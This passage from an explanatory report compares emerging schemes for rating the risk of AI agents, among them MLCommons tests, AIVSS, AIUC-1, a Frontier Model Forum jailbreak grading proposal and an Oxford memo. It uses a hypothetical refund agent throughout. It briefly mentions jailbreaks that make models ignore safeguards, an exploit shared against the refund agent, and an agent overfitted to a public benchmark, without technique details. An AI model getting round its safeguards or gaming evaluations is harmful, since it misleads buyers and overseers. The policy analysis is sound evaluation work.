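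One of the tasks is retail order management, which includes returns. As of December 2025, no agent had done well enough to justify building the first product-level test. To pass a task, an agent had to complete it four times in a row. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass only 66% of tasks. Models have improved considerably since then, so the finding is probably out of date.

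A buyer could use the ladder to decide which refund agents are worth testing further, but a level doesn't show how much money an agent might lose. The fixed order could also mislead buyers, because an agent that resisted every attack but mishandled a few unusual returns would stay below the "secure" level.

MLCommons is also working on privacy. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that it published a draft list of these risks in October, with a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm. The list's 19 authors give no affiliations, but the working group's page profiles Google's data protection officer and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. The group plans to have tests based on the list in 2027, which could improve the privacy line in the refund agent's record, now based on complaints.

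### Government, international and academic work

NIST, which the US government funds, has an AI Risk Management Framework and released a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity in 2025. It also runs ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. In early 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents, mainly concerned with security, identity and how agents work together. This work could help standardise what companies record, but none of it provides a scale for rating a deployment.

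National standards bodies write ISO standards through committees and pay membership fees to ISO, which also sells the documents. ISO has a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and a standard on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090. European standards bodies are drafting a security standard to support the EU AI Act. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free security guide, claims to have shaped both security standards. Such standards can help a rater decide which safeguards to look for, but an agent that issues refunds can also lose money without any security failure.

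The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by AI developers, has proposed a rating for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the proposal grades jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The last two criteria would help assess the refund agent's shared trick, although the proposal rates attacks on models, not on companies' agents.

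The Oxford memo comes closest to meeting the requirements for bands and uncertainty. Caputo and 14 colleagues wrote it after a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, and it names no funder. But it sets no boundaries between bands, and it describes AI risk management as immature. It was written for advanced models that might help someone build a weapon, so a company would have to adapt it for an agent that pays refunds.

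The next table compares the four candidates that have levels, tiers, scores or certificates. "Proposed" means the memo recommends something without working out the details.

| Requirement | AIVSS 0.8 | AIUC-1 | MLCommons ladder 0.1 | Oxford memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Partly: a flaw in an agent | Partly: the vendor chooses the scope | Partly: a product and task | Partly: a model at set stages |
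| Unit of exposure | No | No | Partly: repeated test runs | No |
| Money and other harms | No | No | No | Proposed |
| Numerical bands | Partly: not tied to harm | No | Not yet | Proposed |
| Suitable combination rule | No | Not needed for a certificate | Yes: levels in order, no sums | Proposed |
| Evidence grade and range | Partly: safeguards need proof | Partly: audits and tests | Partly: higher levels need stricter tests | Proposed: safety buffers |
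| Agreement across organisations | Partly: one test of version 0.5 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Re-rating after changes | Yes | Partly: quarterly tests, yearly audits | Partly: refreshed tests | Proposed |

The biggest gap is exposure, which none of the four handles properly, although companies already have the logs to measure it. A shared standard could combine tests from MLCommons, claims data from insurers and the form of the bands from the Oxford memo, but nobody is currently responsible for doing so.

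### Does one number hide too much?

A single figure can hide important differences. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that high benchmark scores routinely mislead teams and that combined scores increasingly obscure how AI systems behave. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, similarly said in a comment to NIST that accuracy alone is not enough to describe an AI system's behaviour.

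Reporting several figures, as in the refund agent's record, answers much of this objection. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* already breaks reliability into separate scores. It shows moderate improvement in highly structured settings but barely any on open-ended tasks, a difference that a single average would hide.

But people may not read a profile. A buyer with 40 products to compare will probably sort them by one column. A profile also doesn't settle which agent is better if one loses $12,000 a year and reveals two addresses while another loses $30,000 and reveals none. The buyer has to make that choice, and a standard with a formula that ranked the agents for everyone would contain a hidden value judgement.

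### Will companies game the ratings?

Once buyers rely on a score, vendors have a reason to improve the score instead of the agent. McGregor and colleagues give the fictional example of a stock-ordering agent that does well on the public benchmark its developer trained it on but poorly on a new test of the same task. They propose withholding some details of the tests and replacing the data regularly. This should help, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether a secret test was any good.

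Spot checks would also help catch large misstatements. Suppose an inspector reviews 1,000 of the refund agent's cases and orders a new rating after finding three or more wrongful refunds. If the true rate is 0.05%, as the company reports, the chance of a false alarm is 1.4%. If the true rate is ten times as high, the inspector has an 88% chance of catching it. If it is twice as high, the chance falls to 8%. For the mass exploit, the inspector could only examine the company's reasoning.

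Penalties would have to be large if checks were rare. If inspectors check 5% of ratings a year and a false "low" rating saves a company $30,000, the penalty would have to exceed $600,000 for cheating to lose money on average, even if every check exposed the lie. An industry body might struggle to impose a penalty that large, though an insurer could refuse to pay a claim.

### Is it too early for a standard?

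A standard could also lock in a bad method. The refund agent's flaw is rated medium under version 0.5 of AIVSS but high under version 0.8. If a regulator had written version 0.5 into a rule, companies might still be using it. Caputo and colleagues accept that the science isn't ready for the best approach, but argue that even imperfect risk management could prevent serious harm and would show where more research is needed.

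Expiry dates can limit the damage from a flawed standard if they apply to the standard as well as to each rating. If a formula lapses after two years, somebody has to defend or replace it. However, ratings made under a new version can't be compared directly with older ones, and frequent changes are expensive for small companies. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee a better replacement.

It would be safer to standardise the records before the scoring formula. If companies agree now on what counts as a case, a wrongful refund and a loss, and record the agent's version with each entry, researchers can apply a better formula to the same data later. Companies that agreed only on a formula and kept only the scores would have to start again when it changed. The definitions can be wrong too, but a company that keeps the original logs can usually recount using corrected ones.
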